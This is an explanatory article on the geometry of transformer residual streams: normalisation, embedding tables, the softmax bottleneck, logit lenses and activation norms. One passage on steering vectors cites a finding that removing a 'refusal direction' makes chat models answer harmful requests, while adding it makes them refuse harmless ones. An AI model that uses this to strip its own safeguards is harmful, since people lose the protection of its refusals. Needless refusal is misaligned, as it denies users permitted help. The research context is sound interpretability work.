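# The geometry of the residual stream in transformer language models, and where steering vectors and soft prompts lie in it

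## The residual stream as a space of vectors

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position, the model holds its state as a vector, which is a list of d numbers. The number d, called the model's width, is the same at every layer. It is 4,096 in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, a few hundred in small models, and more than ten thousand in some large ones. A list of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, so we can ask geometric questions about the model's state, such as how far apart two states are, in which direction a state changes, and which parts of the space the model uses.

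These questions matter in practice because people now intervene in the space directly, either by adding a vector to a model's state during computation to change its behaviour or by training input vectors that do not correspond to any word. Either method can put the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and how much that matters depends on how ordinary states are distributed in the space.

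### From token to prediction

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running state the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow its last token, "is". The model looks up the token's embedding vector, d numbers that it learned in training, and this vector, h₀, starts the residual stream at that position. Each layer l then makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a feedforward block:

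mₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(N(hₗ₋₁))

hₗ = mₗ + FFNₗ(N(mₗ))

N stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector before a block uses it. The attention block also uses the normalised vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what each block adds. An attention block consists of several heads. Each head computes weights over the current and all earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of the vectors there, and multiplies the result by a matrix. Only by this route can information about "France" reach the position of "is". A feedforward block works on one position alone. It computes some thousands of neuron values, multiplies a fixed output vector by each value, and adds up the products. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so with aₗ and fₗ for the two additions of layer l,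 the final state is

h₃₂ = h₀ + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + a₃₂ + f₃₂

The value of h at one layer and one position is an activation. Because the stream is a plain sum, whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do exactly this. They also pointed out that one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix with it, without changing the model's output. In principle, then, a single coordinate of an activation means nothing by itself, and what counts is how vectors lie relative to one another. (In practice training does leave some coordinates special.)

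To make its prediction the model normalises the last activation once more and compares it with the unembedding vector uₖ of every token k in the vocabulary:

zₖ = uₖ · N(h₃₂)

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The score zₖ is the token's logit. The second formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If the model correctly ranks "Paris" first, the 64 additions at the position of "is" have produced an activation whose dot product with the unembedding vector of "Paris" is larger than with that of any other token.

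Some recent models carry several parallel vectors, or streams, at each position instead of one, and use learned matrices to mix them between layers. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe such designs. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models, lists Tencent's Hy4 (November 2026) among the models with four streams, though many others still have one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several, so most of what researchers know about the geometry of activations concerns single-stream models.

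### Direction and length

The dot product a · b multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and sums the results. The norm ‖a‖ is the vector's length, the square root of a · a. Dividing the dot product by both norms gives the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A logit is a dot product, so it depends on the angle between the activation and the unembedding vector and on the length of each. It does not depend on which token's vector lies nearest in the everyday sense of distance, a confusion that the explanatory post *LLM Basics* sets out to correct.

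Normalisation then removes most of the role of length. The usual variant today is RMSNorm, from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*:

N(h) = g ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

Here g is a learned list of d gains, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Doubling h also doubles its norm, so the factor cancels and N(h) stays the same. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how RMSNorm, before applying the gain, moves every activation along its own ray to a sphere of radius √d, which is 64 when d is 4,096. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The older LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the coordinates, which reduces the space by one dimension.

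A block therefore computes the same output for h and for 2h. Where a model also normalises the final vector just before the unembedding, as Llama does with h₃₂, the model's confidence depends on that vector's direction and not on its length. *LLM Basics* treats the length of the final vector as the model's confidence, which is right for the vector that enters the unembedding. Doubling that vector doubles all the logits, so a 73%–27% split between two tokens becomes 88%–12%.

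Inside the model, an activation's length matters only because it affects how much each block can change the activation's direction. Each block adds its output to the stream itself, not to the normalised copy, so the same output turns a longer activation less. For example, an addition of length 10 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 50 by about 11 degrees and one of length 100 by less than 6.

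Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, tested how much direction and magnitude each matter. They displaced activations in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open research model, by equal distances, either rotating them at constant length or stretching or shrinking them without changing their direction. These activations typically had norms of 15 to 25. At a displacement of 1, rotation raised the model's loss, its average penalty for poor next-token predictions, by 0.368, while rescaling raised it by 0.009. The ratio between the two increases fell as displacements grew, reaching 1.4 at a displacement of 20.

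Two of their results keep this from being a general rule. On a test of subject-verb agreement, at a displacement of 5, rescaling cut Pythia's accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it by less than two points. In TinyLlama-1.1B, the one model they tried that uses RMSNorm, the main result reversed, and at small displacements rescaling increased the loss about five times as much as rotation did. One model is not enough to show that RMSNorm is the cause. But normalisation guarantees only that a block's own input does not depend on the stream's length. Rescaling the stream also changes how much its existing contents weigh relative to what later layers add, and that can evidently do harm.

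### Random directions in 4,096 dimensions

Two vectors drawn at random in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, whereas in three dimensions they may form almost any angle. If both vectors have length 1 and we rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1, and each averages 1/d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√d.

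For d = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016. About 99% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04, so they are within about 2.3 degrees of a right angle.

Even a cosine similarity of 0.1 between two learned directions is therefore more than six standard deviations from the value expected by chance. The space can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Among 100,000 random directions, we expect fewer than one pair to have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1. Superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, depends on these nearly perpendicular directions.

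Activations, however, are not spread evenly over all directions. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect activations, gives a baseline angle of 34.6 degrees between prompts. Random vectors would almost never be that close, so they are the wrong baseline for judging how similar two raw activations are.

### Features, sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and soft prompts

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. Much research assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, so that the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, has been useful in practice, though some features seem to need more than one direction.

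A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions without knowing in advance what to look for. It is a small separate network that rebuilds each activation from a large dictionary of learned vectors wₖ:

h ≈ b + Σₖ sₖwₖ

Here b is a constant vector, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping nearly all the strengths sₖ at zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. A dictionary might hold 65,536 latents, of which fewer than a hundred are active at a given token. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation. The dictionary reflects both the model and the choices of whoever trained the SAE.

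A steering vector is a vector added to a model's activations while it runs, to change what the model does. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, define the operation as adding λv at every token position, where v is the vector and the number λ sets its strength. They cite a well-known result from Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Adding it makes a model decline harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The vector v is usually a difference of means, the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set. The addition of length 10 in the earlier example could equally be a steering vector. It lengthens an activation of length 50 by only 2%, so it affects the next block by turning the activation 11 degrees.

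A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors placed at the input, in front of the embeddings of the user's text. A developer might use 20 vectors, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust the vectors' 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers by gradient descent until the model does a task well. Unlike the vectors of an ordinary prompt, these don't have to come from the embedding table. They influence the rest of the text only through attention.

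### Four senses of occupancy

Researchers describe the residual stream as crowded and as mostly empty. Both descriptions can be correct because they rest on different measures of how natural activations (those a model produces when it simply reads text) occupy the space.

One way to count the activations' effective dimensions is principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the activations vary along them. If a few directions account for almost all the variation, the activations have few effective dimensions, however wide the stream is. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on tightly constrained prompts, the part of the geometry through which the stream's contents reach the unembedding has fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of many thousands.

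How much of the residual stream a model uses depends heavily on which texts one includes. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, the pseudonymous tailcalled (2024) collected Llama 3 8B's activations on a single short text, ranked directions by how much of the activations they carried, and then confined every layer's additions to the top n. With 1,886 of the 4,096 directions, the model gave the text the same probability as before. When tailcalled repeated this for 1,291 texts that the model had generated, even the least used direction was among those kept for roughly half of them. Together, these texts therefore used the whole space, although the single text had needed less than half of it. This was a few days' informal work that pooled all layers, and a different cut-off would give different numbers, but the contrast is still informative.

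Dimension can also be measured by counting the features active in each activation. If an SAE reconstructs an activation from 80 latents, that activation lies in a subspace of at most 80 dimensions, about 2% of the stream's width, apart from the constant vector and the SAE's error. Different tokens activate different sets of latents, so over a large body of text the 65,536 dictionary directions can spread variance across every dimension, even though each activation uses only a small part of the space.

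For interventions, closeness to natural activations often matters more. A point can be called off-distribution if it is far from the nearest natural activation or improbable under a statistical model of natural activations. Either test has to use the whole population of natural activations, because two natural activations can be far apart. *Latent Undertow* found that one mistyped letter rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, with hardly any change in norm. This moves the activation by roughly 73% to 94% of its own length, but the result is still natural because text produced it.

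The strictest sense concerns which exact points some text can produce. Mishra and colleagues observe that a model accepts only countably many prompts, and in practice a finite number. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a context of 8,192, the number of possible texts has some 42,000 digits. Each text produces one activation at its last position in a given layer, and any finite set of points has zero volume in a continuous space. Almost all of the residual stream therefore consists of points that no text produces, which Mishra and colleagues call holes. A hole may lie extremely close to a reachable point, though, so a steered activation can have typical variance, active features and distance from natural activations even if no text produces it.

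## Where the vocabulary's vectors lie

A language model stores its vocabulary in two tables of vectors. The input table holds the embedding vectors, and the output table holds the unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into logits. In Llama 3 8B, each table has about 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or roughly 525 million numbers.

Training shapes the two tables differently. An embedding vector affects the model only when its token appears in the text, so a token that the training data never contains receives no gradient in the input table. In the output table, all tokens compete at every position. If y is the correct next token, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the unembedding vector of token k is

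∂L/∂uₖ = (pₖ − δₖᵧ) N(h)

where δₖᵧ is 1 if k = y and 0 otherwise. Each training step therefore pulls the correct token's vector towards the current activation and pushes every other token's vector away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. Even the row of a token that never occurs moves, always away from the activations at hand, until its probability is too small to matter.

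Some models, including GPT-2, use one table for both purposes, which is called weight tying. In the smallest GPT-2, this saves about 39 million parameters in a model of 124 million. Each row then receives gradients from both uses, so its position has to suit both. If the layers of a tied model added nothing to the stream, the logit of token k after token i would be eₖ · eᵢ, the dot product of their embedding vectors, ignoring normalisation. This is symmetric, so "York" after "New" would score the same as "New" after "York". A token's score after itself would be ‖eᵢ‖², which is usually larger than its dot product with any other token. The layers of a tied model therefore have to move the activation away from its starting point to avoid repeating the input, a problem that a model with separate tables doesn't start with.

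### The input table: a cloud around a shared offset

*Mapping the semantic void*, an informal series of posts, measured the input embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and a width of 4,096. Their norms are close to 2, and their average, the centroid, is 1.718 from the origin. Most tokens are between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, but about 500 are farther away, up to 1.3, and about 1,000 are closer, some as close as 0.06.

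These figures are consistent with each other. For any set of vectors, the average squared norm equals the squared norm of the centroid plus the average squared distance from it, and here 1.718² + 1² ≈ 3.95, close to 2². The centroid, an offset that all tokens share, accounts for about three quarters of a typical squared norm. Two random GPT-J tokens, regardless of their meaning, therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, or an angle of about 42 degrees. Subtracting the centroid reduces the average similarity to about zero.

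The narrow band of distances is normal in high dimensions, as readers pointed out after the first post presented it as a puzzle. The distances of Gaussian random vectors from any fixed point cluster tightly around one value. For a perfectly round cloud in 4,096 dimensions, the spread would be about 1% of the distance. The spread for GPT-J's tokens is several times larger, so either the cloud is not round or some tokens' vectors are on a different scale from others.

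The cloud of embedding vectors has internal structure. Linear classifiers trained on GPT-J's embedding vectors identified a token's first letter with 98% success, using one direction for each letter. Clustering the vectors showed that the same few odd tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd", were closest to the centres of many clusters. Averaging the vectors in a cluster cancels much of what distinguishes individual tokens, which moves the centre towards the overall centroid, where the odd tokens were. GPT-J and GPT-3 models often failed to repeat these strings on request.

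The usual explanation is that the training data hardly contained these tokens, so their embedding vectors stayed close to their random starting values. This is not quite enough, because a small random vector around the origin would lie about 1.7 from GPT-J's centroid, not 0.06. The explanation works if every row also received the same offset, for example from a bias in the embedding layer. Distance from the centroid would then measure how far training had moved each token individually, and rare tokens would tend to lie closer because training had few chances to move them. Even so, this distance is an imperfect way to detect glitch tokens, since some lay unusually far from the centroid and others at ordinary distances.

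The series is better known for its experiments with vectors that belong to no token. The experiments added such vectors to the embedding table and had GPT-J complete the phrase "A typical definition of" followed by the new entry. At the centroid, GPT-J completed the phrase with "a person who is not a member of a group". Farther out, the definitions concerned royalty and religious orders, then small round things and holes, and beyond a distance of 500 mostly groups again. The themes varied with distance from the centroid, not from the origin. With a different prompt, the completion near the centroid became "to be" or "to become", so the themes depend on the prompt as well as the vector's position. The series does not explain the themes. The experiments do show that GPT-J produces fluent text for input vectors far from every token, which matters for soft prompts because they need not lie near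 tokens either.

### Do the embeddings form a smooth surface?

Many analyses assume that embedding vectors lie near a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* by counting neighbours. If tokens fill an n-dimensional surface evenly, the number within distance r of a given token grows as rⁿ, so doubling r in three dimensions multiplies the count by eight. The slope of log count against log radius is the local dimension, and a significant change of slope at some radius is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which allows the dimension to fall as the radius grows, as it would for points scattered thickly around a lower-dimensional surface. Only a rise in slope is evidence against a fibre bundle.

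| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the test rejects a manifold | Median local dimension, small radius | Median local dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The dimensions vary a great deal within each model as well. Close to a token in Pythia, the lower quartile is 2 and the upper quartile 235. No single number describes the dimension of the embedding table, and to that extent the paper's title is fair. (Llemma's value of 4,096, identical for all three quartiles and equal to the full width, looks more like a ceiling in the estimate than a measurement.)

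The test rejects smoothness around only 0.10% to 0.14% of the tokens in each vocabulary. A manifold has to be smooth everywhere, so one point where smoothness fails is enough to refute the strict claim that the tokens lie on one. Failure to reject the other 99.9% is not evidence that their surroundings are smooth. However, any finite set of points lies on some smooth surface if the surface may bend sharply enough, so the test can only rule out gently curved surfaces. Robinson and colleagues set the limit on curvature by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

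In GPT-2, the irregular tokens are ones that can only begin a word, while in Pythia nearly all are fragments with little meaning of their own. Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary but different irregular tokens, so training must at least partly determine which tokens are irregular. The paper predicts that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but it did not measure the stability of any answers. It does prove conditions under which irregularities would carry through a generic transformer to its output.

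### Reading 128,000 logits from 4,096 numbers

At the output, the model scores a vocabulary about thirty times larger than its width d. If U is the output table, with one row per token, the logits are z = U N(h). They always lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within a space of 128,000. If we stack the logits for many texts into a matrix, its rank (the number of independent rows) cannot exceed d. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one.

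This is the softmax bottleneck. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates Yang and colleagues' original theorem. If A is the matrix of true log-probabilities and d < rank(A) − 1, then no choice of activations and unembedding vectors reproduces the true distribution for every text. Natural language has so many contexts that the rank of A could be very high.

The bottleneck restricts the full distribution more than it restricts the top choice. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that a model with a width of 2 can identify the most likely token and match its probability to arbitrary precision. For example, if the unembedding vectors lie at different points on a circle, an activation that points at one of them has its largest dot product with that vector, and lengthening the activation widens the gap between that token's logit and the others. Setting all the other probabilities at the same time is harder.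 The paper therefore examines training, where multiplication by Uᵀ compresses the errors on 128,000 logits to 4,096 numbers before they reach the layers below.

The circle works because no vector on it lies between the others. If one does, its token can never win. The convex hull of a set of vectors is the smallest convex region that contains them, for example the triangle formed by three points in a plane. Suppose the unembedding vector of token t lies inside the hull of the others. Then it is a weighted average of them, with weights αₖ that are non-negative and sum to 1, and for every activation

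uₜ · N(h) = Σₖ αₖ (uₖ · N(h)) ≤ maxₖ uₖ · N(h)

The score of t is an average of other tokens' scores, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So t never scores higher than every other token, though a model that samples from its probabilities can still produce it.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) credit this rule to Demeter and colleagues. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, they looked for such tokens in public models. For each token, they ran a fast search for an activation that would make it win, and used an exact method if the search failed. None of the 7 language models, including GPT-2 and BERT, had an unreachable token. Thirteen of the 143 translation models did, and nearly all of those tokens were rare fragments or noise. All 13 models add a bias to each logit, which changes the rule, because a large bias can let a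 token inside the hull win and a low one can stop a token at a corner from winning.

Unreachable tokens become less likely as the width grows, because in many dimensions almost every point is a corner of the hull. In a random table of 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect no unreachable tokens once the width exceeds about 30. Their widest models had 1,024 dimensions and many current ones have several times more, so this geometry probably makes few tokens unreachable today. A token counts as reachable here if some activation would give it the highest logit, whether or not any text produces that activation. Even by this weaker standard, rare tokens tended to be the hardest to reach.

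### Directions the output layer barely reads

The rows of the output table have no meaningful origin. Add the same vector c to every unembedding vector, and each logit becomes

(uₖ + c) · N(h) = zₖ + c · N(h)

The second term is the same for every token. In the softmax it contributes the factor exp(c · N(h)) to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, so it cancels and all probabilities stay as they were. The model's predictions depend only on differences between rows, since log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) · N(h). We could therefore change the norm of an unembedding vector, or its cosine similarity with another, without altering a single prediction. (In a tied model the same change would also shift every input, so there it is not free.)

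For the same reason, any change to the activation that raises all logits equally has no effect. Move the final normalised activation a distance t along a unit vector v, and the logit of token k changes by t (uₖ · v). The standard deviation of this change across the vocabulary is

t √(vᵀ Σ v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, which we can order by how much the unembedding vectors vary along them. A step along a high-variance direction changes many logit differences strongly. The same step along a low-variance direction hardly changes the prediction, and these are the directions the output layer barely reads.

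Later blocks can use a component of the residual stream that would have little direct effect on the output layer's logits. Even at the last layer, a large component of this kind can affect the prediction, because RMSNorm fixes the overall scale of the vector. The large component therefore shrinks everything else and brings the probabilities closer together.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, found that word-level concepts often lie in these low-variance directions. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 27 concepts, such as verb forms and language pairs, from the final-layer activations of 17 models. They then added eigenvectors, from highest variance to lowest, until these captured half of each vector's squared length. On average, the eigenvectors needed held 93% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 76% for random vectors. The comparison matters because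 random vectors also fall largely into the many low-variance directions. By a related measure, the concept vectors lay further toward the low-variance directions than matched random vectors in 13 of the 17 models, with Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), Mistral 7B and OLMoE as the exceptions.

Concept directions built by subtracting the unembedding vectors of paired words leaned towards high-variance directions in all four models checked. Acharya and colleagues also split concept vectors by variance and added the two parts separately during the model's computation. In Gemma 2 2B, the part in the top tenth of directions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 4.8%, while the part in the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8%. The difference was significant in four of five models. However, the researchers chose which steering strengths to count after seeing the results, and they did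 not test whether the low-variance part still changes the concept as intended.

### The causal inner product

Comparing two directions by cosine similarity assumes that the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to think so. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all logits the same but can change the angles between unembedding vectors a great deal.

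In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish steering vectors, which are displacements in activation space, from unembedding vectors, which are readouts that turn an activation into a number. The two are easy to confuse because both are lists of 4,096 numbers. The change of coordinates preserves the dot product of an activation with a readout, which is a logit, but not the dot product of two readouts. Using a readout directly as a steering vector has the same problem.

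Real transformers cannot absorb an arbitrary A, because RMSNorm depends on ordinary Euclidean length and its output always lies on an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. Still, using ordinary angles to compare unembedding vectors needs some justification, which people seldom give.

Park and colleagues look for it in meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Male→female and English→French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. To find it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. This leads to a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have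 no principle for choosing among them and use the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

This is the ordinary dot product after whitening, which multiplies each vector by Σ^(−1/2). Whitening halves components along a direction in which the unembedding vectors have a standard deviation of 2, and multiplies them by ten where the standard deviation is 0.1. The unembedding vectors then vary equally in every direction.

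The formula also gives the vector to add to an activation to change a concept. If γ_W is the direction for concept W in the output table, that vector is λ_W = Σ⁻¹ γ_W. Adding it changes the readout of a separable concept Z by γ_Zᵀ Σ⁻¹ γ_W = 0, so the intervention should change W without changing Z. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ also shifts weight from high-variance to low-variance directions, which would produce the contrast that Acharya and colleagues later found between concepts in the output table and concepts in activations.

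In LLaMA-2 7B, 27 concepts were tested using word pairs. For every concept except thing→part, the differences between paired words aligned with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. One concept was frequent→infrequent, with pairs such as "bad" and "terrible", so the output table contains some information about how common a word is. After the prompt "Long live the", adding the male→female vector to the final activation made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across a set of such prompts, the vector hardly changed the relative probability of "king" and "King". Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related ones, such as those for verb forms, had larger inner products.

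Critics dispute how much the right angles prove. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same whitening to Gemma 2B, the model used in follow-up work on word categories. Joy and sadness came out roughly perpendicular, although opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. Categories of unrelated objects also came out roughly perpendicular, and an untrained, random output table gave the same results. If the width were at least the size of the vocabulary, whitening could make every token's vector perpendicular to every other, whatever the words meant. With a smaller width, high dimension still produces most of this effect. A reader objected that the plots defined their axes using the same words they displayed and would have looked similar in any case. This objection weakens the original plots as much as the replication. The interventions in LLaMA-2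 and the larger values among related concepts are better evidence than the many values near zero.

In a different test, Acharya and colleagues used whitening to carry concept directions from one language to another, then repeated the procedure with a fake covariance matrix that had the same variances but random directions. Over 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrix beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the fake one 51.0%. Whitening therefore did not help with this task, but *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found meaningful features in a whitened output table and none in the raw one. Researchers still use whitening, for instance to compare languages in *When Language Representations Interact* (2026).

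A bigger limitation for steering is that the method only works for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method also describes the fixed output table, not the activations, which change with the input. Park and colleagues left intermediate layers, where most steering happens, to future work.

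### The logit lens

Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can stop the sum early and see what it would predict. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in 2020:

pₗ = softmax(U N(hₗ))

Here N is the model's final normalisation. The lens treats the activation after layer l as if it were the final activation, which is equivalent to setting every later layer's addition to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions converge fairly steadily to the model's final prediction as l increases.

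The logit lens assumes that intermediate activations already have the form the output layer expects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed how badly this assumption can fail. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. Both models use the same table for input and output embeddings, so an activation that still contains much of its token's embedding will give that token a high score at the output. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2 also uses one table for both.

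The lens can be biased even where it gives plausible words. Belrose and colleagues compared its average prediction at each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B with the model's average final prediction and found a gap of 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. The bias arises partly because later layers add vectors whose average is far from zero, and the lens leaves that average out. The directions in which activations vary also drift from layer to layer, often with a sharp change at the end.

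Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned matrix and offset to each layer's activation before the unembedding:

pₗ = softmax(U N(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

Training chooses Aₗ and bₗ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This removed most of the bias and predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth. But it can also make the readings misleading. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that early layers favour very common tokens, which later layers replace with rarer, more fitting ones. If an early activation holds little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final output will produce common tokens anyway, so the early predictions may come partly from the lens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), when a model works through an intermediate step that it never writes down,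 the tuned lens tends to show the final answer instead of that step.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned translation with a measured effect. The Jacobian matrix Jₗ describes how the final activation responds to a small change in hₗ, and the lens computes U N(Jₗhₗ). Because every layer adds to the stream, Jₗ is the identity matrix plus the later blocks' contribution, and the logit lens is the special case that ignores those blocks. The Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position, so researchers fit one matrix per layer in advance. This matrix describes the effect of small changes to first order, and a large steering vector can go well beyond that range.

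## How long activations are and how many dimensions they use

Whether a steering vector is large depends on the length (norm) of the activation it is added to, and that length changes a great deal between the first layer and the last. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total.

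Norms also grow in newer models, but at different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives average rates of 7.7% per layer for Gemma-2-2B, 11.1% for GPT-2 small and 32.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. The Qwen rate can hold for only part of the model, because over all 36 layers it would multiply the norm by more than 20,000. Over the layers analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.4. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that norms often grow by several orders of magnitude from the input embeddings to the final layers. However, Heimersheim and Turner found that norms fell with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

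### Why norms grow

If a block adds the vector a to the activation h, the new squared norm is

‖h + a‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h · a + ‖a‖²

An addition at right angles to the activation must be 30% as long as the activation to lengthen it by 4.5%, while one in the same direction need only be 4.5% as long. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training the layers' outputs point roughly along the original embedding, so the norm can grow about linearly with the number of layers. If the additions had equal length and unrelated directions, the norm would grow more slowly, as the square root of the number of layers.

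For the residual stream to grow exponentially, each block's output must get longer in proportion to the stream, even though the block receives only a normalised copy of it. In GPT2-XL, much of this growth seems to come from the weights. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalised vectors to the feedforward blocks, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 grew at the same rate as in normal use. The attention weights also grew across layers at about the same rate as the attention outputs. The random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as natural activations did, so a block can respond differently to a vector even if it has the same length as a natural activation.

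Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation, which they call a guess, is that the growing norm lets a model shrink old information relative to new. To erase a component, a block would have to add its exact negative, but the block reads a normalised input and has no direct access to the component's true length. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier. A vector added at layer 5 of GPT2-XL would fall to about a fifth of its original share of the norm by layer 41, unless later layers amplified it. The strength of a steering vector is therefore hard to interpret without the typical norm at the layer where it is added.

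### A thin shell at each layer

Activations in the same layer often have similar norms. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, measured the activations of four models at the last token of questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The standard deviation of the norm was 2.5% to 7.3% of its mean. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, by Nelson Guda, reports 2.3% to 3.6% for seven models on 40 short questions. If the coordinates of an activation were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the figure would be about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% for d = 4,096. The measured figures are larger, but still small enough that the activations lie in a thin shell around the origin.

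This is the basis for treating a layer's activations as points on a sphere, as Dalili and colleagues do when they steer by rotation and then restore the original norm. The activations need not be spread evenly over that sphere, however. For example, if every activation contains the same offset of length 90, plus an individual part at right angles to it whose length varies between 30 and 50, the total norm varies only between 95 and 103. Both studies also used only the last token of fairly similar prompts. Vardhan and Sai Teja's activations from Pythia-410M, with typical norms of 15 to 25, filled a much wider band.

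### Massive activations and the first token

The clearest exception is the first token of a text, whose norm in GPT2-XL grows so fast in the early layers that Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages. In many models, a few coordinates at this position reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values, which Sun and colleagues (2024) named massive activations, tend to occur in the same coordinates whatever the text.

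The usual explanation is that these huge values help attention heads add almost nothing to the stream when no earlier token is relevant. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing. Instead, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, where the vector they collect is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in all texts that begin with the same marker. After normalisation, a huge value in a fixed coordinate becomes a nearly constant direction that heads can easily pick out.

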